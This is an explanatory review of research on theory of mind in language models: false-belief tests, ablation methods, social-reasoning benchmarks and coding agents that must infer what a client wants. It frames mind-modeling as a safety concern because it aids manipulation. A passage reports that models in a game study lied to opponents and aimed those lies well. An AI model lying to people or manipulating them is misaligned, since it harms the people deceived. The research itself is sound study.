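# How much useful AI work depends on modeling human minds

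## What it means to model a mind, and how to measure whether a task needs it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. People rely on it when they haggle over a price or guess why a colleague sent a one-line email. An AI system that uses some representation of what a person believes, wants, knows or intends is doing mind-modeling, whether or not anything inside it resembles the human ability. Some of the work people now give AI systems, such as comforting or bargaining with someone, plainly involves mind-modeling. Checking a proof does not obviously involve it. For much other work, such as writing software to a client's request, it is hard to tell just by looking at the task.

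The question matters to AI safety because a system that can work out what people believe and want is better able to manipulate them. If AI systems can do much of their valuable work without modeling people, developers could build them with less ability to do that modeling.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who defined it as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them can help predict behavior. In their experiment, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials.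 All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before moving it.

Premack and Woodruff spent much of the paper on other explanations for Sarah's choices. She could not have been matching objects between tape and photograph, since every object appeared in every scene. But she might have recognized a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without attributing any wish to the actor. They called this explanation associationism and conceded that their first experiment could not rule it out. They also accepted that expectations in very familiar situations do come from associations. The same doubt applies to later tests of animals, children and language models, because a correct prediction of what somebody will do is weak evidence that the predictor represented a mental state.

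The false-belief task deals with one version of the problem. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B looking for food. A can use the chocolate's location to predict that B will look in the basket, without any idea of what B thinks. Bloom and German (2000) credit this point to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others. A useful test therefore needs a case in which the person's belief differs from reality.

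Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, describe the best-known false-belief test. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. Most typically developing children over four give that answer. Younger children usually point to the box, where they know the marble is.

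That question is first order because answering it takes one attribution, that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. A second-order question nests one belief inside another. In the example that Blackburn and colleagues abridge from the original study, John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then go separate ways. Somebody later tells each of them that the truck has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The question is where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The answer is the park, because John believes that Mary still believes the truck is there. Each knows where the truck is and is mistaken only about what the other believes. Children typically pass such tasks between the ages of five and seven. Some psychologists attribute the delay to children first having to grasp that beliefs can be about beliefs, while others think the longer story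 puts more load on memory and language. A machine that fails may also be failing for the second reason.

Nesting can go further, as in Premack and Woodruff's "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", though they say people can comfortably handle only about four steps. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research on language models, describes one test that runs to the fourth order. It also lists seven kinds of mental state that a full theory of mind would cover: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, and what people mean when they speak non-literally. Researchers have studied beliefs far more than the other six. This focus doesn't fit questions about useful work well, because an assistant most often has to get an intention right.

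### Facts, patterns, intentions and nested beliefs

Arguments about whether AI "needs theory of mind" often conflate several abilities. An example from *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps distinguish them. A programmer tells a coding agent to "implement a web scraper", a program that collects data from web pages, without saying which of two software libraries to use.

The agent may know thousands of facts about people, for instance that programmers tend to dislike edits they did not ask for, without representing this programmer at all. It may also predict from patterns, picking the more common library because most people who type this request are content with it. Inferring this particular programmer's intent requires more, such as recognizing that she probably wants the less common library again if she chose it in her last few projects. She may also have left the library out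 of her request because she believes the agent remembers her earlier choice. An agent that represents her belief about what it knows is reasoning about a nested belief, and will not mistake her silence for indifference.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, distinguishes modeling a mind from recognizing patterns by whether the model explains behavior. Software that forecasts a trajectory can predict where something will go but not explain why. He expects the difference to matter most in rare situations, where there are few past cases to learn from. He also calls it an open question how a theory of mind could help there, since a machine would have to build it from observations too.

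Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing models of behavior from models of belief. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) compares three kinds of AI partner in a small cooperative game, where a person and an AI each move through their own environment and score only if both reach the same goal. One kind learned by self-play (practicing with copies of itself), one trained with a model of how people behave, and one trained with a model of what people believe about the AI's intentions. In trials with 300 recruited workers, the partners trained on the belief model did best, significantly outperforming those trained on the behavior model (p < 0.0001). In that game, modeling a nested belief helped more than predicting behavior alone. But the game is built around guessing a partner's goal, and we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary work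 has that structure.

A missing fact can also look like a failure to infer what someone believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a version of the false-belief task in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, someone who finds it will believe it holds chocolate. If it is transparent, they can see the popcorn and have no false belief. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, often missed the change to a transparent bag, and the psychologist Tomer Ullman took such failures as evidence against a theory of mind in language models. Pi and colleagues later traced many of the errors to a missing fact, that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. When they stated this fact explicitly, many of the errors went away.

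### Four ways to take mind-modeling away

The natural way to test whether a task depends on mind-modeling is to remove the mind-modeling and see how much worse the work gets. Researchers do this in four ways, which remove different things.

Researchers can test how much a task depends on information about a person by withholding it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 software tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A coding agent receives a request that leaves out requirements the finished work must meet. It can question a simulated client before it writes any code, and then has to build the software without further help. Comparing runs with and without the missing requirements can show how much the result depends on knowing what the client wants, but not how much depends on inferring it, because an agent that receives a complete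 list of requirements has very little left to infer. *SWE-Clar* partly addresses this with a separate test of understanding. It freezes the conversation when the questions end and starts two independent runs from it, one to write the software and one to answer questions about what the client wants, including things the original client only implied. Across nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that understanding the client helps an agent build the right software, but a generally stronger model would probably do better at both.

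Where a system has a separate user-modeling component, researchers can remove it and measure the change in performance. Zhou and colleagues built a system in which one agent writes code and another maintains a model of the particular user, based on past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the two agents together resolved 59.7% of issues on a benchmark where the user's preferences lay in earlier conversations, while the coding agent alone resolved 18.1%. On a benchmark that only made the instructions vague, the figures were 63.4% and 51.9%. This kind of comparison is easy to run and directly useful for product design. But it measures only what the extra component adds, not how the agent would perform with no mind-modeling at all, because the coding agent is itself a language model and still infers what the user means from each request.

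To test the abilities that a model absorbed in training, researchers have to disable parts inside the network. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what performance is lost. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted a procedure from brain imaging. They gave language models stories that call for attributing a mental state, such as one about a man whose keys somebody has moved while he was out running. The control stories did not call for this, such as one about a printed bus schedule that has gone out of date, much as the man's belief about his keys has. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit in the network (a unit is a single number in a layer's output) and used a statistical test to find the units that responded differently to the two sorts of story. They then set those units, never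 more than 1% of the total, to zero.

It is hard to know what such a removal has disabled, because the selected units may do several jobs and other units that also represent beliefs may survive. In addition, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting units to zero can push a network's activity outside its normal range, which harms performance regardless of what the units were for. Tsvilodub and colleagues themselves describe the insights from this method as limited and coarse-grained.

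Finally, developers can keep the ability out of training, either through data filtering, which leaves chosen kinds of text out of the training data, or by training an agent without any model of human partners, like the self-play agents in the cooperative game. This method comes closest to answering the question that matters for safety, because a system that never had the ability has a chance to find another way to the same result. It is also expensive, since a fair comparison needs at least two trained models. Text about people also teaches much more than how minds work, so a model trained without novels or chat logs will have gaps in its vocabulary and everyday knowledge, any of which could lower its score. Unlearning, or further training meant to remove an ability from a finished model, costs less but again raises the concern that the removal may have damaged other abilities.

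### The specific drop

Almost any removal does some harm, so a fall in the score means little by itself. What one wants to know is how much more a task suffers from losing mind-modeling than from losing an equal amount of something else. The specific drop expresses this as a share of the original score:

specific drop = (score after a control removal − score after the targeted removal) / intact score

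Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 on a task. Disabling a random 1% of its units lowers the score to 75, and disabling the 1% that seem to represent mental states lowers it to 60. The specific drop is (75 − 60) / 80, or about 19%. Without the random control, a researcher would report a drop of 20 points, or 25%, and attribute all of it to mind-modeling.

Research on grammar offers an example of a clear result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that disabling the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered performance by 7.61% on average. Disabling a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%, so most of the loss was specific to the units chosen.

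The results for theory of mind are much weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their targeted removal with an equally large removal of the units that distinguished least between the two kinds of story. Averaged over 20 models, the targeted removal lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks by an estimated 0.25 on the scale of their regression, only 0.06 more than the control removal. On those estimates, the control removal did about three quarters as much damage. Removing the targeted units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where, by a similar amount. Understanding a false-belief story requires that ability too, so even the small specific effect may not be about minds.

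Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found no specific effect in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images, and selected units using only ten false-belief stories and ten control stories. Disabling the selected units hurt the language models' theory-of-mind scores no more than disabling random units or the least active ones did. Disabling units selected by their response to hard arithmetic lowered theory-of-mind scores more than disabling the supposed theory-of-mind units, so with the arithmetic units as the control, the specific drop would be negative. The method probably did not find the right units, a failure that would have gone unnoticed without the controls. The result therefore does not show that these models answer questions about beliefs without representing any.

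So the specific drop depends heavily on the choice of control. Random units are a lenient control, and units that matter for some other demanding task are a strict one. The drop also depends on the scoring. On a test with two answer options, as in Jamaa and colleagues' theory-of-mind benchmarks, guessing scores about 50%, so a model that starts at 80% and loses the ability completely still scores around 50%. Its specific drop cannot go much above 30/80, or about 38%, however much the task depends on mind-modeling.

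The formula also works for the other kinds of removal if someone runs the control. For data filtering, the control would be a model trained with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. For a user-modeling component, it might be a second agent with the same budget that takes notes on the code instead of the user. Zhou and colleagues report no such control. Removing their component lowered the score by about 70% of its intact value on one benchmark and 18% on the other, so those figures are best read as upper limits on the specific drop.

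### Three traps in reading the results

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a drop in performance after removing a user model can mislead, because the system may have lost information rather than the ability to make inferences about the user. When Zhou and colleagues remove the agent that models the user, they also remove the part of the system that searches records of past sessions. If one of those records contains an instruction to use a certain library, the system can follow it without modeling anyone's mind. Their experiment includes a variant that helps separate these explanations, in which the coding agent searches the old sessions itself and has no separate user model. If that variant matched the full system, access to the records would explain the gain. If it stayed near the baseline, the gain would come from inferences drawn from the records, or perhaps just from having a second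 agent do the work.

Another mistake is to overlook the user, who may supply the model of a mind that the AI lacks. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people solve reasoning problems alone and with an AI assistant. People with a stronger theory of mind did better with the AI, but no better alone. *Want to get better at using AI?*, Northeastern University's report on the study, gives examples of what participants typed. Some wrote "Help me answer this question" without supplying the question. Others told the assistant that they were bad at math and wanted an explanation fit for a twelve-year-old. These users had worked out what the assistant didn't know and told it, so it didn't have to infer it.

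An experiment with users like that could suggest that an assistant does fine without mind-modeling when the users were doing it themselves. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of people alone with people plus AI cannot separate what each side contributed. In Riedl and Weidmann's results, for example, the weaker of the two models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 39% of the questions correctly without help, while people working alone managed about 56%. Yet access to it raised people's performance by 23 percentage points. Simulated clients offer more control over what the user contributes. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a supervising model checks that the client's replies stay within the scope of the question, so the agent has to work out for itself what to ask.

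It is also a mistake to treat what present systems do as a guide to what a task requires. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied four techniques for strengthening theory of mind, two based on prompting and two on further training, to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. The techniques raised scores on story-based tests. They brought no statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations with users about mathematics, coding and document editing, and one of them cut Llama's physics score by 6.55 points. GPT-4o did improve significantly in emotional-support conversations.

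This result may not show that coding can do without mind-modeling. Both models date from 2024, and the techniques came from work on third-person stories, so the gains may not have carried over to helping a user with a request. If a task rewards mind-modeling but the systems tested make poor use of it, an ablation will barely change their performance. An ablation can also overstate the need for mind-modeling. A model may rely on its picture of the user because its training data made that the easiest route, and do much worse when researchers disable it, even though a model trained without that picture would have learned to ask a direct question instead.

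## What tests show about mind-modeling in language models

How much a language model could lose if mind-modeling were removed depends on how well it models minds. Since 2023, psychologists and computer scientists have given language models many of the standard tests for children and adults and have built new ones. Recent models do very well when asked directly what somebody believes, but less well when they have to use that belief for something else, which is what an assistant usually has to do.

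### The dispute over false-belief tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven language models 40 false-belief tasks that a research assistant had written for the study, so that the models could not have memorized them. Each task included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right, so it could not solve a task by always picking the answer that doesn't match reality. According to the version published in 2024, two OpenAI models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, from June 2023, solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

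In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman responded to Kosinski's first results by making small changes to the stories, such as making the popcorn bag transparent, which misled GPT-3.5. Ullman argued that outlying failures should outweigh average success. On this view, a model that passes the standard story but fails the altered one has probably learned the story rather than how to model minds.

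People do not fully meet that standard either. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), 757 people given altered stories of this kind failed on half of the alterations. Some of the models' failures may also come from the missing fact about transparent containers identified in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024).

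Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and two weaker models with people on five tests. People and models all scored close to perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and a set of stories about things like lies and misunderstandings, and worse only at recognizing a faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought and put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not include that information. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but did not commit to it when first asked, and the original scoring had counted this as a failure to understand Lisa.

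Meta's LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the faux pas test, but follow-up tests suggested that its score came from a bias toward answering that characters did not know things.

GPT-4 also matched adults overall on questions about nested mental states, and beat them on sixth-order questions, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2025). Sixth order is two levels beyond what Premack and Woodruff thought people could comfortably handle. By then Ullman had accepted, in a co-written review, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), that language models can succeed on tasks designed to evaluate theory of mind in people.

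Researchers have since debated what that success means. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, asked researchers to test models as they test animals, by ruling out simpler explanations such as associative learning one by one. Premack and Woodruff also worried that simpler explanations might account for their chimpanzee's behavior.

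### Wider tests of newer models

Many older tests no longer distinguish between good models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task, most of them from developmental psychology. Average scores were mostly between 90% and 100% on the kinds of questions used in earlier benchmarks. Over the whole set, the Llama 2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%.

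Scores varied widely with the kind of mental state. Most were between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal speech. The median was about 20% on questions about what another person can perceive, although the human annotators agreed on the answers to all of them. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on a test of whether someone knows something because they have seen it, but 96% on a test about hidden emotions, which children usually master later than the first skill.

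Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a median below that suggests a systematic error. Tong and colleagues think the models have trouble separating their own view of a scene from somebody else's. That may be right, but they made the questions about how a scene looks from another position by swapping the nouns in five examples, so a single misreading could have caused many wrong answers. The models also had to answer with a letter and could not reason in writing first.

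Written reasoning helps with altered stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had seen the originals in training. There were seven alterations with two questions each. In total, Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it reasoned first and 7 when it did not, and GPT-5 scored 9.5. These totals are rough because there were so few questions.

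Nearly every model failed on two of the alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The key change seems to be that the flower stays in plain view, so Adu will see it on coming home. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Ullman had found much the same mistake in GPT-3.5. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doubt that it gives them a new way of thinking about minds.

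Conversations are harder than short stories because people come and go. FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk in which someone leaves, misses some information and may return. Models then answer questions, posed in several ways, about who knows what. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all of these questions correctly. GPT-4 scored highest among models in 2023, at 12.3%, while graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun on about a fifth of the material, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

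The rerun replaced the original string matching with a language model as grader, so part of the rise may come from the change in grading. Some answers in the key are also disputable. In one conversation, a man greets a newcomer by the name of a woman who left earlier, and a model lost credit for concluding that he had mixed them up. Other errors were clearer. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 was too cautious, much as GPT-4 had been with the curtains, and left people off its lists unless the conversation explicitly showed that they had taken the information in.

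### A game in which reasoning models did worse

In all of these tests the model only observes. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) has it take part in a version of the board game Decrypto adapted for language models. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered one to four. On each turn Alice draws a code of three of those digits and gives a hint for each digit's keyword, and Bob tries to work out the code. Eve hears the hints but doesn't know the keywords. All the players see the code after each turn, so Eve gradually learns what sort of hint goes with each number. If the hints for number three have been "lightning" and "Zeus", she can guess that another hint about storms also means three. Alice therefore has to find hints that Bob will understand but Eve won't.

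Lupu and colleagues used the game to ask models what other players knew. A model playing Eve first guessed the keywords. The researchers then revealed them and asked what a second interceptor, who had not seen them, would have guessed. Under lenient scoring, which accepted any answer except the real keywords, most models did well, and Llama 3.1-70B, from 2024, scored slightly higher than two newer reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Under strict scoring, which required the model to repeat its own earlier guess exactly, no model scored above 10%. The strict version may measure how repeatable a model's guesses are as much as its ability to model minds.

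The clearest failure came when models played Alice and had to predict Eve's guess. Eve cracked the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama predicted that she would crack it on nearly every turn, including the first, when Eve can only guess at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. These models were using information that Alice had and Eve lacked. Llama avoided that mistake, though it was less accurate than the others at predicting which code Eve would guess.

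Reasoning models did worse at some tasks, but two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were the best at intercepting hints that passed between human players, perhaps because Eve can do much of this by comparing new hints with old ones. When models took Bob's place beside a human Alice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, but it won only about 17% of games, against 40% for the original human pairs. That comparison rests on ten games. The version of the paper presented at ICML in 2026 compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. But the newest models with published scores on these questions date from early 2025, so the comparison with children may no longer hold.

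### Acting on what others know, and on what one doesn't

A second game tests whether a model can act on what it infers about other players. In Ackerman (2026), *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, the model has one teammate, B, and two opponents. Players enter and leave a room in which others are moving objects between containers. At the end of the scene, the model learns which player must say what is in a particular container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell or ask another player something, with a half-point penalty for either, or pass with no penalty.

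Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and an opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. If B has to name what is in the bag, the model should tell B about the ball. If B had seen the swap, the model should save the half point and pass. In the scenes that test self-knowledge, the model leaves while others stay, and then has to answer. It should ask B, since the contents may have changed.

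Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models released since May 2024, the models both with and without written reasoning. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better on any task than always choosing the same action, which would have been right half the time. The most recent models matched the people at modeling what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance on self-knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks, and several recent ones matched the people on self-knowledge. The people came from online channels about AI alignment and were probably sharper than average, so Ackerman uses their results mainly to show that people can do the tasks.

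Ackerman tested whether models failed because they misread the rules, using recent models that answered without reasoning. When he replaced the scene with a plain list of what each player knew, the models' score on self-knowledge rose from 53% to 92%, and their score on telling a teammate's true beliefs from false ones rose from 64% to 97%. The models could evidently follow the rules once they were told who knew what.

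Ackerman also asked the models directly about the original scenes. They correctly described the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time and the teammate's state of knowledge 95% of the time, but they were right about their own knowledge only 61.5% of the time. Their errors with teammates therefore came from failing to use a belief they could describe when making a choice. With self-knowledge, they often failed to recognize that their information might be out of date. This second weakness matters in practice because an agent that does not notice it is missing information has no reason to ask its user for it.

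The game also allowed models to lie to their opponents. Models that reasoned first lied more often, and were better at targeting their lies at opponents who would otherwise have answered correctly. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman suggests may come from training on the models' character.

### Inferring a belief and then using it

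*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examines the gap between describing a belief and using it. Its benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations in which someone lacks a key fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and heads for the cashier. The story doesn't include what Mary sees or believes, so the model has to infer that she can't see inside the closed can.

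Each story comes with three questions. Does Mary know about the mold? Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? If she pays, was that reasonable? Someone who understands the story should get all three right, because Mary has no reason not to pay. The table gives scores for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model (release) | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
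|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A model that scores far below 50% is consistently favoring the wrong answer, which here is the one that would be right if Mary knew about the mold. GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows how this can happen. In that story, a neighbor sees a woman carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked what the neighbor would do, GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous, so the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. It never used the fact that the neighbor could not see the snake.

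Gu and colleagues tried to close the gap with prompts. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state did little, but reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o rose only to 42.2% on judging. Claude's main problem, then, was that it did not use what it had inferred about a person's belief unless reminded of it.

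*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in an economic game that models played repeatedly against an algorithm that adapted to their choices. Asking a model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own raised the winnings of all three models tested this way, and brought GPT-4.1 up to about the human level. GPT-5, which reasons without special prompting, reached that level without being asked to predict first. In a second game, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication better than people did.

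The second and third questions in *SimpleToM* are more relevant to useful work than the first. A user will rarely ask an assistant whether a customer knows about a defect, but may well ask it to draft an email to that customer. Ordinary requests like this lack the direct question that prompts the model to consider what the customer believes.

### Whether a model of minds lies behind the answers

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores cannot show whether a system has a theory of mind, because the tests do not check for a theory, meaning a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Such a model need not resemble the human one, but it should apply the same principles in different settings, and its predictions of what people will do should agree with its explanations of what they have done.

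One study tested GPT-4o in two small worlds. In the first, a character stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o is told what the character believes is inside and which fruit the character likes, and it predicts which container the character will open. In the second world, the character is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every case in one world has a counterpart in the other, with the early film corresponding to the nearby box.

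Within each world, GPT-4o's predictions fitted a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they fitted versions of it that ignored beliefs, desires or costs. But its predictions for matching cases in the two worlds had a correlation of only 0.48, where a single underlying model should give something close to 1. The correlation was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs and 0.18 for those about desires. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action, it did not reliably predict the same action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

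The two worlds may be less alike than the authors assume. A long wait and a walk across a room are both inconvenient, but a sensible person might weigh them differently, and the paper reports no human scores to show how consistent people are. It also tests only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o that answered without reasoning first. The authors expect similar results from other language models but allow that future ones might develop a theory of mind.

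Some results on newer models support the objection. GPT-5 is right 98.5% of the time about what characters like Mary know but 40% of the time about whether they acted reasonably, which would be hard to explain if it used one causal model of Mary. Ackerman found the same kind of inconsistency in models up to two years newer than GPT-4o, which describe false beliefs almost perfectly and then often choose the wrong action.

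Other results count against it. The strict FANToM score, which in effect measures consistency, has risen more than fivefold since 2023, even if some of the rise is due to grading. Ackerman also compared scenes that differed only in how much there was to follow. When models answered without reasoning, extra changes in who knew what lowered their scores, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect. We would expect this if the models were tracking the players' knowledge, and it is harder to explain if they were matching the scene to familiar stories. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at a game designed to be unlike anything in their training data.

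On balance, the objection looks right about GPT-4o, and probably about many answers that newer models give without reasoning. It is less convincing for recent models that reason before answering, but even their good scores cannot show whether they use general principles about minds or work out each case from its details. Disabling parts of the network might help researchers tell which, once they can find the right parts. The difference would show mainly in unfamiliar situations, where a model with general principles should keep giving sensible answers.

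### What is strong, brittle and untested

Current models are strong at saying what a character in a short text believes, wants or feels, even when this involves several levels of what one character thinks about another's thoughts. Lack of ability is unlikely to limit them on tasks that need only this.

Language models do not reliably use inferences about what others think or know. They can fail when nothing in the request draws attention to a belief, when the answer depends on what somebody can physically see, or when the model itself lacks information. Reasoning before answering often helps, but in Decrypto it did not stop models from attributing their own knowledge to an opponent.

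The newest models with scores here are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were scored only on FANToM. Companies have since released stronger models, which may have fewer of these weaknesses. Most of the tests use short, self-contained scenes, but an assistant may have to revise its picture of one person over weeks of work. Ackerman's game tests only knowledge and belief. It doesn't show whether models are as good at acting on desires, emotions or intentions, and intentions matter most when an assistant is trying to work out what its user wants.

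## Coding: working out what the user wants

Writing software for someone involves finding out what it should do and then writing code that does it. A freelancer building a booking system has to learn from the client which cancellations qualify for a refund, then write a program that applies that rule. Only the first task plainly involves the client's mind. Once the rule is written down, a test can check whether the program follows it, regardless of what anyone believes or wants.

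*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) points out that benchmarks for coding agents mainly test the second job, because they give the agent a complete description of the task and no user to talk to. Several newer benchmarks leave out part of the description, and scores fall steeply. This drop is stronger evidence about mind-modeling when only the user knows the missing requirements than when an agent can find them in the project's code and records without considering the user.

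### When only the client knows

In SWE-Clar, a benchmark of freelance tasks by Li and colleagues, a simulated client has the requirements that the first request leaves out. The two cheapest of the nine models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, did all 100 tasks under three conditions: with no client contact, with questions allowed before coding, and with the complete requirements from the start.

| Model and measure | No contact | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
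|---|---|---|---|
| Luna: whole tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Luna: single requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Luna: understanding of the requirements | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| Flash: whole tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Flash: single requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| Flash: understanding of the requirements | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Luna scored 69 points higher when it had the complete requirements than when it had no contact with the user. Asking questions raised its score by 43 points, closing 43/69, or 62%, of that gap. For Flash, asking closed 34/66, or 52%. These shares depend on the scoring. Each task has three to seven requirements, and the software must meet all of them to pass. When requirements are scored individually, asking closed 81% of Luna's gap and 76% of Flash's.

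Not all of the 69-point gap is due to mind-modeling. Some of the details the client supplies are arbitrary, such as how to start the program or what form its output should take. The acceptance tests rely on these details, and the agent has to ask for them because no insight into the client would reveal them. But choosing what to ask does require mind-modeling, because the agent has to work out what this client probably wants but has not mentioned. Comparing these agents with one that asks every client the same fixed list of questions could measure that contribution, but SWE-Clar does not include such a comparison.

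The agents were also weak at choosing what to ask. They could ask as many questions as they liked, but in typical conversations they stopped when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. They could infer some of the rest from the project files. The agents rarely misunderstood a requirement that the client had fully explained. Their later answers about it were wrong 3% to 6% of the time and incomplete another 2% to 15%. Stopping too early fits Ackerman's finding that models often fail to notice gaps in their own information.

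Letting the agents ask later did not help. When Luna and Flash could alternate between asking questions and coding, they passed only 26% and 13% of tasks, and they understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused the client's current wishes with earlier assumptions that the client's answers had overturned. If so, the difficulty lies partly in forming a picture of what the client wants and partly in keeping it up to date.

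Writing the code is still hard too. When given the complete requirements, both models could explain nearly all of them but failed at least a quarter of the tasks. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks when it had to ask questions first. Li and colleagues did not test it with complete requirements, so we can't tell how many of its failures came from not knowing what the client wanted.

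### Asking good questions

Much coding work starts from a bug report. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as a vague summary. They tested six models in three settings. In the full setting, the model got the original issue. In the hidden setting, it got only the summary and could not ask questions. In the interactive setting, it got the summary and had to question a simulated user, who knew the original issue and which files needed changing.

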